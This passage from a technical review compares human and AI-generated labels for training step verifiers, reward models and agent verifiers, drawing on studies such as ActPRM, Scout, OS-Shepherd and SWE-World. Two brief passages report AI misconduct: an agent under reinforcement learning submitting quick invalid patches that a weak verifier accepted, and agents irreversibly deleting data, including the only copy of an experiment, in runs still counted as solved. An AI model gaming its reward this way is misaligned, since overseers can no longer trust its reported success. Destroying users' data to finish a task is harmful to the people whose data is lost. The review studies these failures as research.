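ActPRM reduces labeling by having only the solutions with uncertain predictions labeled. The verifier has many small output layers, each of which makes its own prediction for every step. QwQ-32B labels a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average prediction is less than 95% confident or the predictions differ by more than a small amount. The other solutions stay unlabeled, and the verifier doesn't train on them. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method reached an F1 of 67.3 with half the labels, the same as training on all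 of them. The researchers then ran the verifier on more than a million new solutions and had QwQ-32B label the 563,030 with uncertain predictions. Further training on these raised F1 to 75.0.

The next table puts these results beside the earlier ones. Every verifier in it is a trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| Source of labels | Annotator's own F1 | Labeled examples | Verifier's F1 |
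|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | – | 440,000 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen) | – | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | – | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.6 | 100,000 | about 67 |
| Monte Carlo and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in agreement | 61.2 (judge only) | 1,500,000 | 73.5 |
| QwQ-32B, uncertain solutions only | 81.6 | about 625,000 | 75.0 |

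A verifier trained on 100,000 labels from QwQ-32B scored about 11 points higher than one trained on 264,000 human labels. Duan and colleagues also trained their own type of verifier on the human-labeled PRM800K, and it scored 56.0, so the verifier's design doesn't explain the difference.

The training solutions might explain ActPRM's lead over the verifier trained on PRM800K. ActPRM learned from a broader collection of problems, and a recent Qwen model wrote its solutions. But broader coverage can't be the whole reason, because ActPRM also leads by 79.8 to 63.0 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, the kind of problem that PRM800K covers. The rest of the gap could come from more accurate labels, more labels, or solutions whose mistakes resemble those in the test.

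Human labels can also be outdated. Newer models often make a mistake, notice it and continue correctly, but training on PRM800K usually ignores everything after the first error. Yang and colleagues therefore had a reasoning model label a step as correct if it repairs an earlier mistake or starts a sound new approach, and as wrong if it builds on the mistake. On solutions with this kind of self-correction, a verifier trained on 1.7 million examples labeled this way had a step-level F1 of 82.8, compared with 75.8 for one trained on PRM800K. (This F1 is a different measure from the one in ProcessBench.) In best-of-64 selection on MATH problems, it picked a right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the PRM800K verifier. The step-level test used the new definition of a correct step, which favored the verifier trained on it, but the selection test depended only on final answers.

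### Changing the labels and nothing else

Two studies give cleaner evidence because they relabeled the same solutions. Yang and colleagues labeled solutions totaling nearly a million steps, once by Monte Carlo estimation and once with the reasoning model. The verifier trained on the reasoning model's labels selected better whatever the number of candidates. With 64 candidates, it picked a right answer 78.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels. The gap was wider on solutions from a different model, a version of Llama, at 51.8% and 43.6%. The Monte Carlo labels took about 23,000 hours of computing on A100 chips.

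Xie and colleagues corrected Monte Carlo labels that marked a wrong step as right because a completion had later fixed the mistake. They used a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to find these completions and stopped counting them as evidence that the step was right. One solution in their paper treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A completion that corrects this mistake can still reach the right answer, and Monte Carlo estimation would then label the false statement correct. A verifier trained on the original labels scored this step 89 out of 100, and one trained on the corrected labels scored it 43.

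The researchers also tried to remove some of the remaining label errors during training. After a first round, the verifier scored all the training steps again. Wherever its score differed from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaced the label, and training continued. They did this three times, lowering the threshold each time.

| Training | F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8, solutions by a 14B model | Best-of-8, solutions by a 3B model |
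|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 71.5% | 60.4% |
| Corrected labels | 44.3 | 74.7% | 63.2% |
| Corrected labels, then relabeling by the verifier | 57.4 | 75.9% | 65.4% |
| No verifier, majority vote | – | 75.8% | 66.3% |

All three rows use the same 128,000 solutions, and their order is the same on every measure. This is further evidence that the reversal in the Qwen team's results isn't general.

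The correction raised the labels' agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%, yet the verifier's F1 rose by 14 points. Overall label accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the benefit, likely because the correction removed a systematic error. Wrong steps that a model can easily repair probably have features in common, so a verifier trained on the uncorrected labels can learn to accept them.

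Relabeling by the verifier can't fix every error either. The method assumes that a large gap between score and label means the label is wrong. This makes sense for a stray error that contradicts the labels of similar steps. But if the verifier has already learned a systematic error, its score agrees with the wrong label, so the method leaves that label in place.

### Random errors in step labels

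In *Rethinking Reward Models*, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by flipping some of the human labels in PRM800K. Step verifiers that output only a score were very sensitive to these errors, while those that write out a check before scoring were more robust.

This is compatible with the theory, in which random errors leave the order of the attempts unchanged, because the theory concerns a single judgment per attempt and a step verifier combines many. Suppose 10% of step labels are wrong at random, so that the verifier learns to give correct steps 0.9 and wrong steps 0.1. If it multiplies the step scores, a flawless solution with 30 steps gets 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. A five-step solution with one wrong step gets 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07, and ranks higher.

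Random labeling errors also damage the training data. When developers train only up to the first step labeled as an error, a solution with 20 correct steps stays intact only if all 20 labels are right. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of that is 12%. Otherwise, the verifier trains on a correct step labeled as an error and on none of the steps after it.

Lee and colleagues prove a related result without assuming this scoring rule. Under certain assumptions about how errors at different steps are related, the expected squared error of a step verifier's score, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For an outcome verifier, this error stays below a fixed limit.

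In the researchers' comparison on math problems with human step labels, step verifiers that only output a score were better at selecting solutions than outcome verifiers of the same kind. This advantage disappeared on questions from 14 subjects, where Llama-3.1-70B had labeled the steps. The subjects and solution lengths also differed, so the AI labels may be only part of the cause. The researchers recommend outcome verifiers where step labels are noisy. An outcome verifier needs only one label per attempt, which developers can often get from an answer key.

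### Reward models trained on preferences

For preferences, the classic comparison is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Lee and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had PaLM 2 compare them again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2's, then measured the accuracy of both on held-out human preferences. They also used each reward model to train a language model, and people judged the language models' answers.

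| Task | Accuracy, trained on human labels | Accuracy, trained on AI labels | Resulting language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | People preferred the one trained with AI feedback 50% of the time |
| Helpful answers | 76.0% | 67.8% | People preferred the one trained with AI feedback 52% of the time |
| Harmless answers | 72.1% | 69.7% | 88% of answers harmless with AI feedback, 76% with human feedback |

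The reward models trained on AI labels were 2 to 8 points less accurate, but the language models trained with them were as good or better. Part of the accuracy gap may arise because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels, so a reward model could score higher by learning those annotators' habits, including ones that don't make answers better.

Another result in the paper supports the same conclusion. PaLM 2 labeled the summaries once with a basic prompt and once with a detailed one. The detailed prompt's labels matched human labels slightly more often, but the reward model trained on them was less accurate (74.2%, compared with 77.9% for the basic prompt). The language model trained with that less accurate reward model was still significantly better than the one trained with the other. The researchers say that a comparison of two training runs can't establish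 much.

They also used a much weaker annotator, the smallest PaLM 2, which is the same size as the reward model. Its labels matched human choices only 62.7% of the time, but the reward model trained on those labels matched them 66.4% of the time. The reward model was probably slightly more accurate than its annotator because some of the annotator's errors, such as picking an answer because of its position, were random. The resulting language model still beat the untrained baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the largest PaLM 2 supplied the labels.

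Training a reward model on the small annotator's labels may still have made the final summaries worse. When the small PaLM 2 scored summaries directly during training instead, people preferred the resulting summaries to those produced using the reward model 60% of the time. The reward model had learned from summaries written before training began, so it may have become less reliable as the language model's summaries changed.

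### Human labels made with AI help

More recent work has made it harder to separate human labels from AI labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built a set of 40 million preference pairs and measured what human annotation added. They started from a reward model with an average score of 71.0 on a group of benchmarks and trained it further on pairs that people had checked in three different ways:

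| What the annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also the type of task, the qualities to look for and guidance for that pair, all written by a language model | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and rules for using them | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The full procedure required annotators to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. In a separate test, checking by language models alone added only 0.1 points.

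The three groups of annotations covered different pairs, and reward models trained on the groups already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The 0.4-point gain for unaided people is therefore too small to distinguish from no gain. The 3.2-point gain is real, but the people who produced it used AI tools. The experiment shows that annotators need a way to check claims, but not how well an AI annotator with the same tools and rules would have done.

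The project also provides strong evidence that unchecked preference labels contain more than random errors. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the training data didn't improve the reward model, while adding checked pairs kept improving it. The researchers then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in pairs that had failed their checks and trained on those as well, which raised their best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Swapping can only help if the original labels were wrong more often than right, so the checks had found groups of pairs that were mostly mislabeled.

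### Dividing the work between people and models

Liu and colleagues used their human labels mainly to guide the AI labeling. In each of eight rounds, they tested the current reward model on pairs that people had labeled. If the model preferred the wrong answer, they retrieved eight similar unlabeled pairs. If it preferred the right answer with probability p, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which ranges from one pair when the model was confident to four when it barely preferred the right answer. Several language models then labeled the new pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. This procedure raised the reward model's score by 0.9 points over plain AI labeling. Having people check the pairs themselves raised it more but is much more expensive.

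ActPRM collects labels where the verifier is uncertain, so it misses mistakes the verifier makes with confidence. The Skywork procedure instead collects them where the reward model's judgments differ from people's, so it also catches confident mistakes if the human-labeled set includes some. The two methods could be combined by having people label a random sample to expose confident mistakes and a strong model label the uncertain cases.

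More AI or human labels don't always help. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, adding AI feedback to human feedback produced summaries no better than those from human feedback alone. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) produced labels even more cheaply, using simple rules such as "prefer the longer answer". These labels improved reward models when the original set of ordinary labels was small, but helped less as that set grew. On one large dataset of human preferences, the length rule was right only 52% of the time. Even if its errors were random, it would take hundreds of such labels to give as much information as one correct label.

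### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of using human or AI labels, researchers would have to give both annotators the same attempts and the same written definition of success. They would then train two copies of one model in the same way on equally many labels. The test labels should come from other people, so that neither verifier scores higher for copying its annotator's habits. Each verifier should then steer a copy of the same agent.

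*RLAIF vs. RLHF* comes closest to a direct comparison. It used the same pairs for both sets of labels and also measured the effects on the trained language models. For summaries, the two reward models started from different versions of PaLM 2, but when Lee and colleagues started both from the same version, the one trained on human labels still led by 4.5 to 6.3 points. The larger problems are that the test favored human labels and that PaLM 2 is long out of date.

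For step labels, all the clean comparisons are between automatic methods. Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues compare Monte Carlo estimation with a judge, and Xie and colleagues compare original labels with corrected ones. Whenever these studies or ActPRM include a verifier trained on human labels, the labels come from PRM800K. Their results for human labels are therefore evidence about one dataset from 2023, with the solutions and instructions of that time, rather than about human annotators in general.

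PRM800K also makes a better experiment possible. A current reasoning model could label the same solutions under the original instructions, and researchers could train one verifier on the model's labels and another on the human labels. If the two verifiers then differed in accuracy when tested against new gold labels, the problems and solutions could not explain the difference, because both verifiers would have trained on the same ones.

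## Agent verifiers built from human-verified and from AI-generated labels

The evidence for agents so far comes from whole systems rather than controlled comparisons. Scout, a verifier from 2026, learned from 1,904 trajectories with human-verified labels on every step. OS-Shepherd, from the same year, learned from about 100,000 trajectory judgments by language models, with no new human labels. Other developers label attempts by running tests instead of having a person or model judge them.

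### Where Scout's labels come from

Rahman and colleagues built both Scout and TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 trajectories, from a collection of real agent runs. Most are attempts at tasks from TerminalBench or from SWE-bench, where an agent must fix real issues in GitHub software projects. A small set comes from BixBench, a collection of bioinformatics analyses.

The labels use the definition of an error from the start of the report, which counts a wrong decision only if it leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Annotators judged only the agent's thought and action, not the environment's response. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. Their agreement was good for agent trajectories, with a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contains a mistake and 0.73 on which step it is.

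The labels are human-verified but not purely human-made. For the coding and terminal runs, the step labels build on two existing collections of annotated agent traces, which the researchers checked and standardized. In the BixBench version of the annotation tool, annotators also saw the correct answer and suggestions from language-model judges, and were told to verify each step themselves. Two annotators who read the same suggestion may agree partly because of it, so the kappas could somewhat overstate how well they would agree independently.

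### A mistake is not a failure

The paper often calls a run "failed" when annotators marked a mistake in it, but many such runs solved their task. Of 2,518 runs, 343 succeeded despite a marked mistake, and 588 failed without any single decisive mistake. The label therefore doesn't match the task's outcome in 37% of runs.

The mismatch is worst in software engineering, where 56% of solved runs and 50% of unsolved runs contain no marked mistake. A verifier that reproduced the labels perfectly and accepted exactly the runs with no marked mistake would have a J (the share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted) of only 0.06. On terminal tasks, J would be 0.34. The labels are accurate by their own standard, but they are weak evidence of whether a coding agent fixed the issue.

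The gold labels also miss some of the agents' worst actions. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the task still counted as solved. A safety audit with a language-model judge flagged 65 unsafe actions across the collection, and 54% of them were in steps that the gold labels mark as correct. The labeling rule allows this because deleting someone's data doesn't necessarily lead away from solving the task. A verifier trained on these labels would learn to accept such steps.

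### Human verdicts, machine-written reasons

Scout writes an analysis of a trajectory and ends with a verdict on every step, so its training data must include analyses as well as verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash wrote these analyses from each trajectory and its gold labels, and the researchers regenerated each analysis until every verdict matched the labels. Because Gemini had the labels, the matches show only that it could write an analysis supporting them, whether or not they were correct.

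Scout started as Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, and first learned to imitate these analyses. It then wrote its own, four per trajectory, and GRPO reinforced the ones whose verdicts were closer to the gold labels. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout marks as correct, and R_i the share of wrong steps that it marks as wrong. The reward is

r = 0.7 · R_step + 0.3 · V

where V is 1 if Scout is right about whether the run contains a mistake, and 0 otherwise. For a run with a mistake, R_step = R_c · R_i. For a run without one, R_step is 1 if Scout marks every step as correct, and 0 otherwise.

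Rahman and colleagues explain why simpler rewards fail. If every step had to match, almost every analysis of a long run would score 0, and GRPO would have nothing to compare. If the reward were the average of R_c and R_i, an analysis that marked every step as correct would score 0.5 without finding any errors, a score that is hard to beat when 91% of the steps in the training data are correct.

Suppose 6 of the 30 steps in a run are wrong. An analysis that catches 3 of them and falsely flags 2 of the 24 correct steps has an R_i of 0.5 and an R_c of 0.92. The average of the two is 0.71, only modestly better than the 0.5 for an analysis that flags nothing. Their product is 0.46 and the full reward is 0.62, while flagging nothing scores 0 on both.

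The verdict term matters early in training, when Scout may miss every mistake in all four analyses, leaving the product at 0 for each. In a flawed run, an analysis that flags a step other than the mistaken one still earns 0.3, more than one that flags nothing, so Scout can learn from the difference before it can locate mistakes.

### Scout and the frontier judges

Six general models looked for the first mistake in each TRAVERSE run. The last two columns give the precision and recall of their judgments on whether a SWE-bench run contains any mistake.

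| Judge | First mistake found, SWE-bench | TerminalBench | BixBench | Precision, SWE-bench | Recall, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% | 60.9% | 82.0% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% | 63.7% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% | 65.3% | 62.1% |
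| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% | 66.0% | 31.7% |

No judge found the first mistake in more than a third of the coding or terminal runs. The judges did better on BixBench, where runs are much shorter. Their answers were also often close. GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench rises from 21.9% to 48.7% if answers within three steps of the labeled mistake count as correct. When a run goes wrong gradually, the choice of exact step depends partly on the annotators' conventions, which a judge given only the written definition has to guess.

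Rahman and colleagues say that detecting a mistake is much easier than locating it, and cite detection F1 scores (here the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of up to 70% on SWE-bench and 88% on TerminalBench. But a judge that flagged every run would score nearly as high. About 51% of the SWE-bench runs contain a mistake, so flagging them all would give an F1 of 67.5%, which only GPT-5.5 beats. On TerminalBench, where 75% of runs contain a mistake, flagging them all would give almost 86%.

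Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger frontier models on 258 held-out trajectories, 207 of them from terminal tasks. It also balanced missed mistakes and false alarms more evenly. It could still locate mistakes on BixBench, although its training data included no scientific tasks.

### Choosing among an agent's attempts

For best-of-N selection, Scout scores each attempt by its estimated probability that the attempt is correct. The table compares the success rate of single attempts with the rates after selection by Scout and by two general models.

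| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Single attempt | Scout | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% | 84.3% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| BixBench | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% | – | – |

The highest possible success rate is that of an oracle that picks a successful attempt whenever one exists. Rahman and colleagues took their Terminal-Bench attempts from Kwok and colleagues, who put this ceiling at 92.1%. The two groups report slightly different single-attempt rates, so their sets of attempts may not be identical. If the ceiling is about the same for both, Scout achieved roughly four fifths of the possible gain.

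Scout leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by only about five of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Gemini 3 Flash by only three of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The 75.6% baseline on SWE-bench Verified is the single-attempt rate of Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scores higher on its own, at 76.8%.

A more serious worry is that Scout's training data may include attempts at the same tasks used in selection. Its training runs come from TerminalBench and several versions of SWE-bench, including Verified. The researchers kept the 258 test trajectories out of the training data, but they don't report doing the same for the selection tasks. Scout could therefore have learned from other agents' attempts what a correct solution to a particular task looks like. BixBench doesn't have this problem, and Scout gained 3.1 points there when selecting from 16 attempts per task.

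Rahman and colleagues attribute the larger gain on Terminal-Bench to the training data, about three quarters of which are terminal runs. The labels may also contribute, because mistakes predict failure much better on terminal tasks than on software engineering tasks.

### OS-Shepherd's labels

Sun and colleagues had found in their study of judges that combining judges' votes helps little, because judges tend to be wrong about the same trajectories. But a training set, unlike a benchmark, can leave out the trajectories on which judges disagree. They therefore had several strong judges score each trajectory, with varying numbers of screenshots, and collected 321,631 verdicts. They kept a trajectory if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. About 85% of the trajectories passed, or some 70,000. Each supplied up to two training examples, one with only a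 verdict and one that also rated the quality of the run, for a total of 96,600 examples.

If two top judges are both wrong on about 3% of trajectories, as estimated earlier, then roughly 3–4% of the labels they agree on are wrong, and a stricter panel should do a little better. That is an excellent error rate for labels this cheap, but the remaining errors are the ones that strong judges share.

As with Scout, each example includes written reasons. Most come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, because freely mixing different models' styles made early training unstable. Where Gemini's verdict contradicted the agreed label, the researchers used the reasons from a judge whose verdict matched the label.

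Training started from Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 35 billion parameters and had two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate the examples. The second used GRPO on about 3,100 trajectories, mostly failed runs that look like successes. The researchers chose trajectories that the first-stage model judged incorrectly in its most likely answer but correctly in some random samples, so there was a correct answer to reinforce. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for anything else.

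"Correct" still meant the label the judges had agreed on, so this stage could teach the model to catch deceptive failures that the judges had caught, but not those that had fooled all of them.

### How close the student came to its teacher

Sun and colleagues tested the finished verifiers against OSReward's human gold labels. This is a stricter test than Scout's, because matching the AI annotators whose labels were used in training does not in itself raise a verifier's score.

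| Model | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Balanced accuracy, hard subset | Failures caught, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 76.7% | 98.9% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 82.2% | 92.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 36.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 64.3% | 60.1% |
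| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 90.2% | 86.2% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

The smaller student scored within two points of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model whose reasons it mostly imitated, and matched it on the hard subset. Neither student came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on that subset. The larger student was barely better than the smaller one, as one would expect if the limiting factor were the labels or the five screenshots each model receives.

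Much of the improvement comes from greater strictness. On the hard subset, OS-Shepherd-9B's accuracy is 21 points higher than its untrained base model's, but its balanced accuracy is only 6 points higher. The two gains differ because 70% of those runs are failures and the base model accepted nearly all of them. The researchers say the second stage mainly changes where the model errs rather than how often. They saw the same pattern on three older benchmarks, where the verifier caught more failures but balanced accuracy stayed roughly flat.

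Greater strictness is still useful for filtering. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts, 51% of the attempts that the untrained 9B model accepts are real successes, compared with 73% of those that OS-Shepherd-9B accepts. But changing only the cut-off would not help best-of-N selection.

Sun and colleagues did not use OS-Shepherd to select attempts or train an agent, so whether it would improve an agent is an open question. They estimated that the 51,200 verdicts needed for a modest reinforcement-learning run would cost about $4,000 from Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 from OS-Shepherd-9B.

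### Labels from running tests

For software tasks, developers can judge an agent's attempts by running the project's tests instead of using annotators. An attempt succeeds if the tests that exposed the bug now pass and the ones that passed before still do. Running the tests requires a working copy of the project with all its dependencies, usually in an isolated Docker container. Many projects fail to build, and training an agent takes thousands of containers.

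Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, trained a verifier to predict the test results instead. They ran agents in real containers, recorded whether the tests passed, and kept 21,000 examples, half of them successes. The verifier reads the issue, the agent's changes, the code of the tests, and the reference patch, which is the fix that the project's developers made. It then writes a simulated test report and a verdict.

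Here the labels are as accurate as the tests, yet the verifier was right only 75.4% of the time with 32 billion parameters and 77.0% with 72 billion. GLM-4.7, a general model with a carefully written prompt and no training for the task, reached 76.8%. Accurate labels can't help much when the outcome is hard to predict from the input. A human reader would also struggle to predict whether a change breaks one of dozens of tests.

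In a smaller experiment with 4,000 examples, a verifier trained only on results was 57.8% accurate, and adding step-by-step reasoning to the same results raised accuracy to 71.2%. Another language model wrote the reasoning after seeing the real test output, much as Gemini did for Scout.

The 32B verifier raised an agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2% by choosing among eight attempts. Two older verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6%. Sun, Song and colleagues credit the simulated test report, since the older verifiers give only a yes-or-no probability after reading the trajectory. But their verifier was also given the reference patch and the tests, which probably explains much of the gap. Neither would exist for a new user request, so the method makes more sense for training on old issues whose projects no longer build.

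Agents do seem to learn from the simulated environment and the verifier's reward. Agents fine-tuned on 5,700 trajectories collected in the simulated environment solved 52.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.4% for agents fine-tuned on trajectories from real containers. Reinforcement learning with the verifier's reward raised the main model's score from 52.0% to 55.0%. When the reward came from a version of the verifier trained without reasoning, the agent's attempts became much shorter after about 20 steps, because it had learned to submit quick, invalid patches that this verifier accepted.

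A verifier can also do well without the reference solution. In *MedAgentGym*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained one for agents that write code to answer questions about medical data. They labeled each attempt by running the code and comparing its output with a known answer. When the 7B verifier chose among 16 attempts per task, the success rate rose from 17.0% to 41.7%. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have raised it to 45.0%, so the verifier achieved 88% of the possible gain. It was trained on about 5,700 trajectories, and roughly half were the agent's own attempts, so it had seen the kind of mistakes it would later have to spot. The low starting rate also left a lot of room for improvement.

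Test results can also be wrong. Sun, Song and colleagues had to discard runs because broken containers gave meaningless output. And tests check only what someone thought to test. In 3 to 14 of the runs that Rahman and colleagues audited, depending on which judge did the audit, the agent had irreversibly destroyed something but the run still counted as solved.

### What else differs between the systems

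These results don't show which source of labels is better, because nearly everything else about the two verifiers differs too. Scout takes text from coding and terminal runs as input and was trained on step labels. OS-Shepherd also takes screenshots, and it was trained on verdicts on whole runs, with about 50 times as many examples. No test covers both verifiers, and neither team trained the same verifier once on human labels and once on AI labels.

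Scout's lead over the frontier judges has the same problem. The judges had no training on the task, whereas Scout was trained on labels made under the same rule as the test labels. Its lead therefore combines the effect of label quality with the effect of training on any reasonable labels. The second effect can be large, since AI labels alone raised the 9B model's accuracy by more than 9 points in OS-Shepherd. Training a second Scout on the same 1,904 runs, with step labels from GPT-5.5, would separate the two effects.

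Human labels would probably matter more in that experiment than they would have for OS-Shepherd. The best judges are right about whole computer-use runs nearly 90% of the time, so keeping only the labels they agree on leaves few errors. But they match the annotators on where a long run first went wrong less than a third of the time, so filtering by agreement would have far fewer correct labels to select from.

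## Training runs with wrong labels or weak verifiers

Some researchers deliberately add errors to the labels or rewards, train a model on them, and measure how much worse it performs. The reported drops in performance range from less than one point to 30 points. Most of these experiments use math, code or database questions rather than long agent runs, and their definitions of an error vary widely.

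### An answer key that was supposed to be all wrong

In 2025, several papers suggested that reinforcement learning hardly needs correct labels. According to Zhu and Kang, Shao and colleagues trained a math model on answers that were all supposed to be wrong. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it scored within 5 points of the same model trained on correct answers. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the rewards at random, and their model still gained 67 points on MATH-500.

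Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of Shao and colleagues' wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems have several valid answers, and the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program didn't recognize a correct answer written in a different form. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and used a second model to catch differences in notation. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. (If the true share of correct answers were 16.4%, a sample of 20 would contain 8 or more only about 1% of the time, so some may remain. On the other hand, a final check of 100 examples by hand found no mistakes by the second model.)

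When trained with GRPO on the wrong answers in the cleaned set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers. It also scored 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from two math competitions, AIME and AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting any answer in a box. This helps explain why training on wrong answers can seem to improve a model. The model learns to present its answers in the format the test expects, which raises its score.

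With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points. Training on random integers as answers was worse, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained one. Hardly any attempt matches a random integer, so the few rewards probably went to lucky guesses.

The loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The contamination therefore explains most, but not quite all, of the earlier result. If the loss grows at a steady rate, removing the correct 16% should increase it by about 1.5 points, but Zhu and Kang's model fell about 4 points further behind than Shao and colleagues' did. Either the last few correct answers have a disproportionately large effect, or the training runs differed in some other way.

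### Why noise corrections didn't help

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 30% of its attempts and gives one wrong answer in 20%. If the answer key lists that wrong answer as correct, the attempts that give it get a reward of 1 and every correct attempt gets 0. The false negative rate is then 100% and the false positive rate is 20/70, or 29%. J, the share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted, is therefore −0.29, and training pushes the model toward the wrong answer.

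Suppose half of the problems have a faulty key of this kind and the rest have a correct one. The model then gets a harmful signal on the first half and a perfect signal on the rest. Averaged over all problems, the verifier accepts 50% of successes and 14% of failures, so J is 0.36. The theory of random errors would predict slow but steady progress from that average, because it doesn't account for the difference between the two halves.

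A correction based on average error rates can't identify which answers are wrong. Zhu and Kang tested five modified algorithms with 50% wrong answers, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, for which they supplied the true error rates. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points behind plain GRPO with correct answers. They did not test El Mansouri and colleagues' correction, but it also models errors as random flips, so there is little reason to expect it to do better here.

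The model was unusually likely to give the wrong answers in this experiment, because it had produced them itself before training. Its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong answers than on correct ones. It also explored less and wrote shorter solutions, with the average length on AIME problems falling from 1,343 to 932 tokens. An annotator whose mistakes differ from the agent's would probably do less damage at the same error rate, since the agent would rarely produce the wrong answers that the annotator's labels reward.

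### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also studied human errors in BIRD, a collection of questions about databases. Each question comes with a reference query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. During training, a model receives the reward if its query returns the same result as the reference query. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 training examples, with one of them proposing corrections and another checking each one. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%.

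They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both versions of the 600 examples. The models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected version. The test questions came from a version of BIRD that an outside company had corrected, so the less accurate models didn't lose points for disagreeing with faulty test answers. The forward correction failed again, leaving models trained on the original data 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected data with plain GRPO.

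This is some of the best evidence that errors in human labels matter, because nobody added the errors deliberately and the same examples appear in both versions. It also shows that the errors affect larger models. But a 62% error rate is extreme, so we can infer little from the experiment about what happens when experts get 5% or 10% of labels wrong.

### Replacing old AI labels in medicine

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of AI-generated labels for MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark that asks a model to calculate a medical score, such as a patient's risk of stroke, from a written case. For the original labels, GPT-4 extracted the facts from each case and a program applied the formula. The errors included an albumin value that GPT-4 had apparently copied from the hemoglobin result, and a formula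 for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, that counted one item twice.

Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the scores, with web search and a tool for running code. The model didn't see the old labels and could answer that a case lacked the necessary information. They ran it five times per case and generally kept a label if at least four runs agreed. By this standard, at least 27% of the original test labels were probably wrong or belonged to cases with no computable answer.

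Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 test cases chosen from those where the old and new labels differed most, with one physician per case. The new labels matched the physicians' answers in 74% of these cases and the old ones in 20%.

Two copies of Qwen3-8B were trained with GRPO on the same 4,593 cases, one copy on each set of labels:

| Test | Trained on old labels | Trained on new labels |
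|---|---|---|
| 50 cases with physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases, graded against the new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Before training, the model got 28% of the physicians' cases right. Training on the old labels therefore raised its accuracy by about 10 points, less than half of the 24-point gain from training on the new labels.

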